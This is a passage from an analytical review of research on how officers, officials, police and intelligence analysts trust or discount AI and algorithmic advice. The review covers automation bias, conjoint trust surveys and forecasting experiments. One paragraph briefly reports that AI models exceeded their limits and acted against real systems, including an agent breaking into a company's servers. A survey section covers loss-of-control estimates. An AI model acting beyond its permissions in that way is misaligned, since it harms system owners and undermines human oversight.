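An Australian experiment also suggests that people rely on what they can see for themselves. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers short films in which a stranger approached friendly troops carrying, for example, a rifle or a camera. The trainees controlled a simulated remote weapon and had to decide whether to shoot. Some films carried labels like those of an AI system that recognises objects, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels made no detectable difference to the decisions, and Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees trusted their own eyes enough to disregard them. With 81 people, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and a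 label reading "rifle" puts less pressure on a trainee than a recommendation to fire. The experiment also had no civilian group, so it cannot show whether the trainees' military education mattered.

Carelessness could also explain some of the gap between cadets and civilians. A person who clicks at random both before and after the advice will start right and finish wrong in 25% of the rounds with wrong advice, and each of these counts as automation bias. The public sample's rate was 18.2%. Its members did barely better than chance in the practice rounds, so quite a few may have misunderstood the task or not tried. The cadets, whose own course director had asked them to take part, may have paid more attention.

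Another problem is that the public answered in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues defend the comparison partly by arguing that identifying the aircraft requires no knowledge of technology. They also argue that the cadets' training is the most important difference between the groups, but the comparison needs to establish that. They accept that wider use of AI tools contributed to the cadets' higher background scores. Cadets may have learned to check AI answers by noticing chatbots' errors, such as invented references, rather than through military training.

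Nationality and selection could matter too. Horowitz and Kahn adjusted for country in their 2022 analysis, but the West Point regression doesn't, so it compares Americans with a mixture of nine nationalities. West Point also selects its cadets from many applicants, and they may have been more careful than other students before they arrived. Testing new and final-year cadets in the same month, alongside American civilian students, would address several of these problems. Randomly assigning some cadets to a course on automation bias would be better still.

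### From cadets to serving officers

Participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice, so the task measured errors of commission but not errors of omission. A cadet who is good at resisting a wrong label might still miss an aircraft that the software never pointed out.

The cadets also had no time to become complacent. They received advice for ten rounds, and it was right only about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that found people make more automation bias errors with a consistently very accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. A duty officer may see a warning system perform correctly for months before it fails.

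The cadets were also at the start of their careers. They had more AI background and more skill at the task than the public sample, but they had not yet commanded a unit as officers or answered for a decision in war, so the results can't show how seniority affects deference. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". He and his co-authors recommend repeating the experiment with non-commissioned officers, mid- and late-career officers, and members of other services.

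Repeating the task with individual officers would still not test how orders affect their decisions, since each cadet was free to reject the advice. Kahn and colleagues note that standing procedures could require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. A lieutenant who correctly judged the algorithm's reliability might then follow wrong advice because her superiors required it. They suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory.

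## What senior officers and officials say they trust

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. These officers are far senior to the West Point cadets, and the American military will draw its generals and admirals from among them. He asked how much they trusted various AI systems but did not observe them using one.

### How a conjoint experiment works

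Asking an officer whether she trusts AI reveals little, because her answer should depend on what the AI does, how often it is wrong and who supervises it. In a conjoint experiment, researchers give many such features several possible values each and ask participants to rate random combinations.

A researcher studying how people choose flats, for example, might show them a cheap flat that has a garden but is far from work, then an expensive one that has no garden but is close to work. The researcher randomizes each feature separately, so flats with gardens have the same average rent and distance from work as flats without. If people rate the flats with gardens higher on average, the garden is the reason.

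Each of Lushenko's officers rated nine scenarios. All of them began with US Army forces adopting a new AI-enabled technology in a large war against a peer adversary. Nine features then varied at random:

- the platform (ground, air or space)
- the purpose, such as strikes, intelligence collection, protection or relaying communications
- the precision (moderate, substantial or maximum)
- the degree of autonomy (manual, fully autonomous or "mixed-initiative", in which a human keeps some control)
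- the number of civilians killed
- the number of soldiers saved
- the contribution to the mission
- the regulation (none, American or international)
- another country that had adopted the technology, such as China, France or Saudi Arabia

Officers rated their trust in each system from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral and one point on the original scale equals 0.25.

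He ran the experiment in October 2023 and published it online in January 2026. His earlier commentary on it, the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, puts the sample at nearly 100 officers, who gave more than 800 ratings. He calls this a convenience sample that does not represent the US military. Most of the officers were between 36 and 55.

### What raised and lowered officers' trust

| Feature | Comparison | Change in average trust (0–1 scale) |
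|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths | Highest level instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
| Precision | Maximum instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| Regulation | International instead of none | +0.09 |
| Autonomy | Full instead of mixed-initiative | −0.09 |
| Purpose | Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| Mission | High contribution instead of medium | +0.05 |

Civilian deaths affected trust the most. Raising them from the lowest to the highest level lowered trust in a system by about one and a quarter points on the five-point scale and brought its average down to 0.47, just below neutral. One officer distrusted any system that could cause 1,000 to 2,000 civilian casualties to save at most two soldiers, but would accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many American soldiers.

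Officers also placed more trust in more accurate systems. Their trust averaged 0.59 for systems of moderate precision, 0.62 for substantial precision and 0.70 for maximum precision. Trust should rise with accuracy if reliance is calibrated, but the total increase was less than half a point on the original scale.

Officers trusted mixed-initiative systems more than either fully autonomous or manually operated ones, so more human control did not always bring more trust. Their average trust was 0.68 for mixed-initiative systems and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. They were especially wary of fully autonomous strikes.

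The officers preferred some regulation to none, but the experiment doesn't show that they cared whether the rules were international or American. The average was 0.67 under international rules and 0.66 under American ones, a difference that was not statistically significant, though Lushenko emphasises the effect of international regulation. He says a 2023 study he wrote with Kreps and others found that precision and human control raised public support for AI but regulation made no difference.

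Of these purposes, intelligence collection, which averaged 0.68, is the closest to an AI analyst's work, but the two are still quite different. A drone collects intelligence when it photographs a missile base, whereas an AI analyst has to judge whether the adversary intends to fire the missiles.

Average trust was around 0.65, or about 3.6 out of 5, regardless of the platform or the other countries using the technology. That average includes scenarios in which many civilians died. Lushenko describes the officers as sceptical, but on average they leaned towards trust, with conditions. He also says the findings contradict claims that service members defer uncritically to machines. The experiment can't settle that, because no machine gave the officers any advice.

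### Differences by rank and generation

Lushenko found only limited differences between ranks, which he attributes to a strong shared professional culture among senior officers. The narrow range of ranks in his sample may explain this equally well. The sample leaned heavily towards field-grade officers (majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels in the Army), so it offers little evidence of how colonels differ from lieutenants. It also had fewer than 100 people, so the groups for each rank were small and only large differences between them would stand out.

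In November 2023, Lushenko extended the experiment to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers across the United States. The cadets trusted AI-enabled technologies more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly ones that contributed most to the mission.

The two groups also differ in age, generation and length of service, so the difference in their stated trust doesn't show that trust falls with seniority. Greater stated trust also doesn't mean that cadets would make more mistakes with AI, since the West Point cadets seldom followed its wrong advice.

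Lushenko discussed the generational difference with two philosophers, Sparrow and Henschke, in the US Army War College podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*. Sparrow says that people who grow up with a technology may learn that the old fears about it were groundless, or they may stop noticing problems that were real all along. The cadets' greater trust could reflect either process. To tell which, a researcher would have to compare their trust with how well the systems perform.

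Lushenko and Sparrow also studied cadets in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024), which examines the common assumption that junior personnel will trust AI in future wars. On the podcast, Lushenko said their research showed that cadets can be trained to trust "minotaur warfare", in which an AI directs human soldiers, about as much as they already trust AI used for strategic decisions. If training can raise trust, it could produce automation bias as easily as calibrated reliance, depending on whether cadets also learn when the system fails.

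### From battlefield technology to advice for leaders

The scenarios in Lushenko's experiment concern a technology that troops use after a war has begun, but he presents the experiment as evidence about AI in strategic-level decision-making, where leaders debate the use of force. In the scenarios, no leader receives an assessment from an AI, and no one has to decide whether an attack is coming. Lushenko described the experiment in an earlier commentary as a study of trust "on the battlefield".

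Before giving their rating, officers also learned how many civilians had died, how many soldiers the technology had saved and how much it had helped the mission. A president who receives an AI's estimate of an adversary's intentions knows none of this. Lushenko defines trust as the decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. But an officer who gives a low rating to a system that killed hundreds of civilians may be condemning the result, even if she thinks the system worked as intended. The largest effect in the experiment may therefore have little to do with whether officers would believe an AI.

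Lushenko argues that officers' attitudes toward AI carry over from one level of war to another. Senior officers have to fit tactical operations into campaign plans, and campaign plans into strategic aims such as deterrence, so they may apply the same considerations at each level. He cites Miron and colleagues (2025), who found that senior British officers at the Joint Services Command and Staff College drew on largely the same factors when judging tactical, operational and strategic uses of AI.

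So officers would plausibly ask similar questions about an AI analyst, such as how accurate it is and who oversees it, though they might weigh the answers differently. Lushenko cites research showing that service members distinguish between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room. He takes this as a sign that they think carefully about what a technology is for, but it also gives reason to expect them to trust the two to different degrees. He suggests that anyone who doubts that the findings carry over should repeat the experiment with scenarios about deterrence or ending a war.

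One officer wanted more than 95% accuracy from any strike system that operated without an accountable human. Officers could not easily apply that standard to an AI analyst, because there is no long record of nuclear crises to test the analyst against.

### A survey of 111 national security practitioners

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked directly about nuclear decisions. The researchers ran it for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, with support from the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligent AI until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely.

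The institute sent 350 invitations through professional networks and respondents' suggestions, offering $150 to each person who completed the survey. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 111 people did. Of the respondents, 87% had served in the US government, typically for about ten years, and they included retired generals and former under secretaries. In addition, 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. They were therefore closer to the people who advise presidents than the War College officers were, but Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that the sample probably overrepresents people who see AI as an important policy issue.

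#### Loss of control

When asked how likely it was that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, respondents gave a median answer of 33%, and the middle half of answers ranged from 15% to 75%. The Institute for Security and Technology's web summary of *AI and the Future of National Security* mistakenly reports the 33% as the share of respondents who expect this to happen.

The survey also included questions on the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and on the highest such risk society should accept. Of the 56 people who answered both with a figure, 45% put the risk in a higher range than their own limit, and another 16% put it in the same range.

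Humans can also lose control without an AI escaping, by gradually ceding agency to it. Some 39% of respondents placed this among their top three threats to US national security. One worried about not knowing what people had outsourced to AI, or which of their own skills had declined as a result. An official who stops checking an AI's estimates because they are usually right would be a small example.

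#### Nuclear weapons

The 42 respondents who answered the nuclear questions were mostly specialists in defence or in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Half were concerned about bringing current and near-term AI into nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that warn of an attack and carry orders to nuclear forces. Another 29% were neutral or had mixed views, and 21% were positive. Even if the 42 were a random sample, the 50% figure would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

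When respondents ranked the risks, 62% put erroneous or ambiguous AI-assisted recommendations in their top three, and the same share included automation bias under time pressure. Limited transparency came next, at 52%. All respondents saw the options in the same order, which may have raised the rankings of options near the top of the list.

Respondents were willing to trust current AI with some protective functions but were far less willing to trust it with command authority. Several wrote that a system whose reasoning an operator can trace might earn trust, but that a large language model could not, because no one would have time to check its output before a nuclear decision.

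Of the full sample, 96% said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 73% named intelligence analysis and early warning among the functions that could benefit most from AI. These views are compatible, since AI could improve warnings without helping to decide the response. But the requirement for a human decision would still be met if a president ordered a strike because she believed a false warning from an AI.

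#### What happened after the survey closed

The survey ended before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which their models had exceeded their limits and acted against real systems. At the launch event, Tkeshelashvili said that a lot had happened since the survey (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). The estimates of loss of control might well be higher if the institute asked again. The effect on trust in AI analysis is harder to guess, because an official could be alarmed by an AI agent that breaks into a company's servers and still believe another system's count of missile launchers.

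### Why stated trust can differ from behaviour

In 2023, Kreps and colleagues used the term "trust paradox" to describe how people are more willing to use AI than to trust it. Lushenko said on the podcast that senior officers similarly "have been enculturated to support capabilities they don't trust". He attributed this to military leaders' belief that AI will change warfare and that the United States must adopt it to keep its advantage. Such an officer might rate an AI warning system 2 out of 5 and still act on its alert, though perhaps less readily than a colleague who gave it a 5.

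Officers may also rely on AI less than their stated views suggest. An officer may approve of a system in principle but overrule it when lives are at stake, because she will be held responsible for the outcome. Lushenko notes that service members can be so sceptical of an AI that they constantly intervene in its decisions and lose the benefit of having it.

Officers may also report the attitude they think their profession expects. Lushenko acknowledges that trust in AI can be partly performative, since military leaders set norms about new technology that their subordinates follow. He argues that the conjoint design reduces this problem, and it probably does for single features, because an officer rating nine features at once reveals less about any one of them. The design does less to hide general enthusiasm for AI or general caution about it.

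A crisis might widen the gap further. Lushenko points out that his officers faced none of the anxiety or lack of sleep that comes with a real one. The practitioners could fill in their survey over several sittings. They ranked automation bias as a risk to nuclear systems, but their ranking doesn't show whether they thought they were prone to it themselves, or whether knowing about it would protect them. At West Point, general attitudes to AI did not predict which cadets followed its wrong advice.

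Researchers could measure the gap between officers' stated trust in AI and their actual reliance on it by testing both in the same people. Officers would first rate their trust in an AI analyst. Then, in each of a series of simulated crises, they would estimate the chance of an attack, see the AI's estimate, and revise their own under a time limit. If officers who reported low trust moved as far towards the AI's wrong estimates as those who reported high trust, their stated caution would offer little protection against its errors.

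## Practitioners and civil servants given algorithmic advice

An officer can overstate her caution about AI in a questionnaire without consequence. Some researchers have gone further by giving working officials information or advice from an algorithm and recording how they responded.

### AI on both sides of a crisis

*Algorithms and Influence* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022) reports two survey experiments on US national security experts. The experts responded to crises between states in which their own side or the rival used AI.

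The experts were less likely to take military action when an AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. In the scenario about the rival, they thought an accident that killed American troops deserved retaliation more if it involved an AI-enabled weapon than if it involved only human operators.

The first result looks like distrust of AI and resembles the reluctance of the Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* to approve strikes based on a machine's intelligence. Whether this distrust is under-reliance depends on the AI's accuracy, and its effect depends on what the intelligence indicates. Doubting an AI's report that the enemy is about to attack gives an official less reason to strike first, while doubting a report that the enemy is standing down gives her more.

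Distrust, too, may be only part of the explanation. An official who orders a strike based on an analyst's assessment can question the analyst beforehand and point to the analyst's judgment afterwards. The official may hesitate to act on an AI's analysis, even if she thinks it is just as good, because she would carry more of the blame alone.

Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg take the second result as a sign that practitioners forgive an AI's mistakes less readily than a human's. Similarly, psychologists have found that people who see an algorithm make a forecasting mistake often switch to a less accurate human. But blaming a rival is different from losing faith in an adviser. The experts may have thought the rival was reckless to use a weapon it couldn't fully control, which is a judgment about the rival's leaders more than about AI.

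So AI made the experts more cautious in one situation and more inclined to retaliate in the other. Lin-Greenberg's summary for the Cato Institute, *Perceptions of AI and Crisis Decision Making*, notes that theories of how states behave often rest on how leaders perceive or misperceive a rival, and that AI can alter those perceptions. *Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the American think tank CSIS based on crisis wargames with experienced national security professionals, also expects information about AI capabilities to influence how states manage escalation.

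### National security professionals as forecasters

Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg compared decisions made with AI and human analysis. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) tested whether people rely more or less on advice when they think it comes from an algorithm. They used the two-step procedure, in which people give one estimate before the advice and one after it.

Most of Logg and colleagues' participants were ordinary people. In one experiment, 202 of them guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds and could then revise their guess. Some were told that the estimate was the average guess of earlier participants, and others that an algorithm had computed it from those guesses. The average weight of advice, the fraction of the distance that people moved towards the estimate, was 0.30 when they were told it came from people and 0.45 when they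 were told it came from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues call this preference "algorithm appreciation". Active researchers who were asked to predict the result of a similar experiment expected the opposite.

Their fourth experiment compared 301 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, with 70 US national security professionals. Most of the professionals were government employees or contractors, and 67 were men. The professionals made forecasts at work more often than the lay group did, but averaged only 3.7 on a scale from 1 (barely ever) to 7 (several times a day).

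Both groups guessed the weight of the man in the photograph and made three forecasts:

| Question | Outcome | Advice | Error of the advice (Brier score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does the man weigh? | 164 pounds | 163 pounds | – |
| Will Tesla deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016? | No (76,230) | 20% | 0.08 |
| Will a North American country, the EU or an EU member impose sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage by the end of 2016? | Yes, on 29 December | 12% | 1.55 |
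| Will the United Kingdom trigger its exit from the EU before July 2017? | Yes, on 29 March | 54% | 0.42 |

The advice on the forecasts came from Good Judgment Open, a tournament in which thousands of people predict world events. Everyone saw the same numbers, but the survey attributed them to an algorithm for some participants and to people for others (the tournament's forecasters for the forecasts, another person for the photograph).

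The professionals gave advice much less weight than the lay group did, a difference of 0.6 standard deviations. Their average weights were below the 0.30 that Logg and colleagues treat as typical. As in the earlier experiments, lay people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from other people, while the professionals heavily discounted both.

### Discounting all advice

The professionals therefore showed no particular dislike of algorithms. The two groups differed more over algorithmic advice than over human advice because lay people gave advice more weight when it came from an algorithm, and the professionals did not. Logg and colleagues cite an earlier study that found the same reluctance when no algorithm was involved. Experienced attorneys who estimated verdicts gave less weight to a second opinion than law students did.

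Refusing an algorithm's good advice still counts as algorithm aversion, even if the person discounts human advice just as much. But an agency's best response depends on the cause. If its staff distrusted algorithms in particular, it could give them the same estimates from a panel of human forecasters. The professionals in this experiment discounted human forecasters too, so that would probably not help them.

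They may simply have been surer of their own estimates. In another of the experiments, lay participants chose whose estimate of a state's airline traffic would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm's, but only 66%, still a clear majority, did so when the alternative was their own. They made this choice before seeing the information or forming an estimate, however, and an official who had spent a month working on her view would probably find it harder to give up.

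Subject expertise doesn't fully explain the professionals' behaviour. Logg and colleagues expected them to feel expert on the two political forecasts but not on the photograph or Tesla's sales, and the overall gap between the groups combines all four tasks. The professionals were also older than the lay group, mostly men, and competing for a different prize (more accurate forecasts earned more entries in a raffle for an iPad instead of $10). Logg and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups probably differed in many ways besides expertise.

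Participants who reported more familiarity with algorithms took less advice from both algorithms and humans. The study measured familiarity by asking how certain they were that they knew what an algorithm is, so it captured their confidence rather than their knowledge. Horowitz and Kahn's Dunning-Kruger account of the aircraft experiment, by contrast, implies that people who overrate their understanding of AI should defer to it more. Because the more confident participants here also discounted human advice, the result seems to reflect general self-confidence more than a view about machines. However, people can know what an algorithm is without understanding a particular system, so a better test would ask how well they understood the one advising them.

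The result for lay people may not extend to government officials. The human advisers in these experiments were other participants or forecasters, whereas an official's alternative to an algorithm is usually a trained analyst. In *Theory of Machine* (Logg 2017), an earlier version of the research, participants preferred a human expert to an algorithm whatever the subject. They also preferred people's advice on subjective decisions. Lay people's appreciation of algorithms is therefore compatible with the hesitation that Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg found among experts, because those experts were comparing AI with human intelligence analysis.

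### The cost in accuracy

Logg and colleagues measured the accuracy of the forecasts with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no event, it is:

Brier score = 2(*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely confident forecast that turns out wrong scores 2, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.5.

The professionals and the lay group were about equally accurate when the advice came from people, but the lay group was more accurate when it came from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues attribute this to how heavily the professionals discounted the algorithm's advice.

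An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose an official begins with a 70% chance that Tesla will reach its target, a 40% chance of cyber sanctions and a 30% chance that Britain will trigger its exit in time. Her errors depend on how much weight she gives the advice:

| Forecast | Ignores it (0) | Moves slightly (0.1) | Goes halfway (0.5) | Adopts it (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
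| Cyber sanctions | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.10 | 1.55 |
| British exit | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

She would have done better to ignore the advice on sanctions, but she couldn't have known that beforehand. If she had discounted all the advice to protect herself from one bad piece, she would have lost more on the other two questions than she gained on sanctions.

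Moving halfway toward the advice helps even when the adviser is no better than the official. If the two forecasts are *p* and *q*, the score of their midpoint is the average of their two scores minus (*p* − *q*)²/2. On the Tesla question, the official's forecast scores 0.98 and the advice scores 0.08, which average 0.53. The forecasts are 0.5 apart, so the midpoint scores 0.125 better than that average, at about 0.41. Over many questions, an official who is exactly as accurate as her adviser would therefore score better by splitting the difference than either would alone. The gain is largest when they disagree most, which is when she is likely to find the advice least believable.

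An estimate that combines many people's judgments usually deserves even more weight. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told lay participants that an algorithm had based its estimate on the guesses of 314 people. They argue that participants should have given that estimate a weight of 1, but participants gave it 0.34 on average. So although lay people were more willing to use algorithms, they still relied on them too little.

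The size of the professionals' loss in accuracy is much less certain than the fact that they took less advice. Everyone forecast the same three events, and two of them nearly turned out the other way. If Tesla had sold another 3,771 cars, the advice on that question would have scored 1.28 instead of 0.08. If the sanctions had come three days later, the advice would have scored 0.03 instead of 1.55. The statistical tests (p = 0.042 for the interaction between the adviser and the group) account for chance differences between participants but not for the choice of questions. With three different questions, the professionals might have lost no accuracy, or much more.

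The advice was not especially good on these questions either. Copying it on all three would have produced an average score of 0.68, worse than the 0.5 from answering 50% every time. Following it improved a person's accuracy only if her initial forecasts were less accurate than the advice, or if she followed it more on the questions where it was right. The case for giving such forecasts more weight therefore rests more on their longer record and the mathematics of averaging than on this experiment.

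It is also unclear how much the professionals' knowledge helped them. When given human advice, they were no more accurate than the lay group. They may have known little more about these events, or they may have started with better forecasts and lost that advantage by taking less advice. Comparing the accuracy of the two groups' first estimates would distinguish between these explanations.

Officials would struggle to learn from such losses at work. Logg and colleagues note that the outcomes of some political forecasts are not known for years or even decades, so a person who discounts good advice may never find out. The same delay hides an algorithm's errors, which is one reason people might keep following a bad algorithm.

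### Selective adherence

An official who expects an adversary to back down may accept every reassuring estimate from an AI and reject every alarming one. Researchers call this selective adherence, which means following an algorithm when it agrees with what one already believes. It would produce what Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss, the loss that results from following advice on the wrong occasions.

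Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested for automation bias in the Netherlands using predictions of teachers' performance. In their first experiment, participants received a prediction that other evidence contradicted, and were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. The researchers describe this as no evidence of automation bias, but they were testing for extra deference to algorithms, so participants could have relied too much on both advisers.

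Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of low performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. When they repeated the test with civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no selective adherence. They suggest that a recent scandal over the Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits had made the civil servants more alert to bias. If so, the civil servants' restraint might not last, or extend to beliefs that no scandal has called into question, such as a long-held view of a foreign government.

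*Just Like I Thought* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested professional beliefs instead of stereotypes. The participants were 124 Dutch police officers who had worked on the street. Each officer read up to three scenarios (a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing) and had to choose between two places to intercept the fleeing suspects. A mock AI, based on a system the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the places.

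Selten and colleagues learned from interviews with officers which location most police would favour. For example, officers said cash machine robbers nearly always escape by fast car along a motorway, so a location near the motorway matched their professional judgment and one near a neighbouring town did not. The experiment randomly varied which location the AI recommended and whether it gave a reason. Officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7.

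| Recommendation | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts with professional judgment | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Matches professional judgment | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Police officers placed more trust in recommendations that matched their professional judgment, by about 0.38 points after statistical adjustment, and were more likely to follow recommendations they trusted more. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers are prone to confirmation bias (favouring information that supports what they already think), and that automation bias is less of a risk in front-line work than in other automated fields.

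The evidence for the first conclusion is weaker than it sounds. If an officer knows from experience that robbers use the motorway, it is rational for her to put more trust in an AI that recommends the motorway. She would be biased only if she gave her own belief more weight than its accuracy justified, and measuring that would require knowing how often officers and the AI were right. Selten and colleagues recorded which location officers chose, but the fictional suspects had no true escape route, so no choice could be marked right or wrong.

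The link between trust and behaviour was also weak. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 28% higher odds of following the AI (95% confidence interval 1% to 62%). At that rate, an extra 0.38 points of trust would raise an officer's chance of following the recommendation from 50% to about 52%. Her own opinion of the two locations could affect her choice much more directly, without changing how she rated the AI.

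The experiment also does not establish that officers resist automation bias. On average, they rated even the unwelcome recommendations above the midpoint of the scale. Another group of officers received no recommendation, and their choices would have shown how much the AI changed officers' decisions. Selten and colleagues left this group out because it didn't bear on their registered hypotheses. They recommend studying officers who use a reliable system repeatedly.

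### Whether explanations help

In the police experiment, explaining a recommendation made no significant difference to officers' trust, although an explanation should help if officials reject unwelcome advice because they can't see the reasons for it. Average trust rose by a quarter of a point for recommendations that conflicted with officers' judgment and not at all for those that matched it, but chance could easily account for the difference between the two results. The explanations, such as a reminder that robbers often flee by motorway, were one or two sentences long and would have taught experienced officers little.

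A later experiment on predictive policing, which uses AI to forecast crime, compared written, visual and combined explanations. According to *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), the combined form raised trust among retired police officers but did not improve decisions. None of the explanations helped the officers or lay users develop appropriate trust, meaning trust that fits the system's merits. For a government adopting an AI analyst, this is more worrying than no effect, because a more persuasive display could make officials trust the system's advice more without making them better at judging it.

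### Language models and national leaders

In these experiments, the advice was a number, a location or a finished piece of intelligence. A language model can also produce arguments for its estimate and replies to objections, so the professionals' resistance to a number alone may not predict how they would respond to a conversation. An official could use the conversation to find a flaw in the estimate. She could also ask leading questions until the model produced reasons for what she already believed, which would make selective adherence easier.

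*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared 107 national security experts with players simulated by language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models took the experts' place instead of advising them, so the comparison can't measure how much an expert would defer to a model.

According to a VCU Wilder School news post, Whyte's *Bolts from the blue* used two large crisis simulations with military and policy professionals. It compared having no AI, using AI for decision support, and giving AI the authority to decide. The other experiments don't distinguish between AI that advises and AI that decides. The distinction matters because an official can be wary of an AI's advice and still agree to let it run part of a response, particularly if she thinks people would be too slow.

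None of these experiments tested serving presidents, prime ministers or defence ministers. Leaders could be more confident in their own judgment than the professionals in Logg and colleagues' sample, or more used to depending on advisers. Leaders also seldom receive estimates directly. Staff who discount all outside forecasts might leave an accurate one out of the briefing. Staff who trust only advice they agree with might pass on the estimates that support their own view, which would look to the leader like independent confirmation.

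## Intelligence analysts and the officials who read their assessments

An AI's judgment usually reaches a minister through an analyst, who decides how much of it to accept and how to word it. The minister then decides how much weight to give the analyst's assessment. Either of them can rely on the AI too much or too little, and the minister may not know that an AI was involved.

The CIA is already bringing AI into analysts' work. In April 2026, its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had more than 300 AI projects the year before and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes the report as written with no human involvement, a stronger claim than the one Defense One attributes to Ellis.

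Ellis also said that AI "coworkers" would help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's analytical standards, but wouldn't do the analysts' thinking. But deciding whether to change a finished draft is a different task from forming one's own judgment, and the draft may determine which explanations the analyst considers.

### Experiments on how analysts use AI recommendations

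*The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023) reports four experiments on how people respond to AI recommendations. Hood works for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the US government. Two of the experiments used intelligence staff, but his main finding about non-experts comes from the two that used members of the public.

In those two experiments, 103 and then 157 online workers played film executives. They looked at posters for invented films, read a recommendation from an AI called Artemis, and chose whether to begin or cancel production. Hood designed the task to resemble an analyst's decision to accept an intelligence product on an AI's advice. Participants gained five cents for each choice that matched the majority view of earlier participants and lost five cents for each one that didn't.

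Hood made some participants feel like experts. Everyone read tips about film posters and then took a test, but only half received tips that helped with the questions. In the first experiment, people with the useful tips rated their own expertise at 5.1 out of 7 and the others rated theirs at 1.6, although hardly any participants had worked in film. Hood also varied the wording of Artemis's advice, which described success as either "likely" or a "75-percent probability". For some participants, the wording switched from one style to the other between the practice round and the real task.

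People who felt inexpert accepted more recommendations when the style changed, while the change had little effect on those who felt expert. Whether Artemis used words or numbers made little difference in itself. Hood had expected a change of style to look like a mistake and discourage people from accepting the recommendations. He suggests instead that people who doubt their own understanding rely on the adviser when the task becomes less familiar.

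The evidence for this is weak. In the first experiment Artemis always recommended production, so a participant who approved every film would have looked deferential. Hood reports a p-value of 0.07 for the result and calls it significant, though the test statistic beside it implies about 0.046. The effect shrank in the second experiment, where Artemis recommended both for and against production. Participants also didn't give their own answers before seeing the advice, so some of their agreement probably reflected what they already thought. Because there was no correct answer about which films to produce, accepting more advice can't count as automation bias.

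Hood assigned the feeling of expertise at random, so differences in real skill can't explain the result, which is an advantage over the aircraft studies. But for the same reason, the result doesn't show whether junior analysts defer more than senior ones, although it is part of the reason Hood advises managers to consider how they distribute experts across teams. The national security professionals who discounted all advice on their forecasts are a closer match for experienced analysts.

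Hood's other two experiments used intelligence staff. For the first, he recruited 75 imagery analysts, of whom 47 finished. They averaged about eight years' experience. They counted the four-door sedans in four blurry satellite images with the help of an AI-generated count. One group saw only the AI's figure. The other saw a table of results from six statistical models, with measures of how well each fitted the data, and used these to pick the best model's count.

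Hood calls the table a "high explainability" format. It shows that the models disagree, but it doesn't explain why any particular car counts as a sedan. In the sample Hood reproduces, the six models put the number of sedans at 4, 6, 7, 8, 24 and 26, while an analyst in the other group would have seen only the 4.

The analysts with the table made fewer errors, 3.9 on average against 6.1 (p = 0.03). Their answers were no closer to the AI's count, so they didn't do better by relying on it more. Hood had drawn the AI's counts at random from a range centred on the right answer, so any one of them could be far off. Perhaps seeing six conflicting estimates made analysts count more carefully, but he didn't test this.

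Hood also concludes that experienced professionals engaged only grudgingly with the more explainable AI, but his results conflict on this point. In his statistical analysis, the table was associated with less dislike of the AI, but he writes in his discussion that analysts disliked the AI more. His summary says they reported relying more on the AI when they had the table, but in his figures the reliance they reported was slightly lower with it (3.35 against 3.72 on a seven-point scale).

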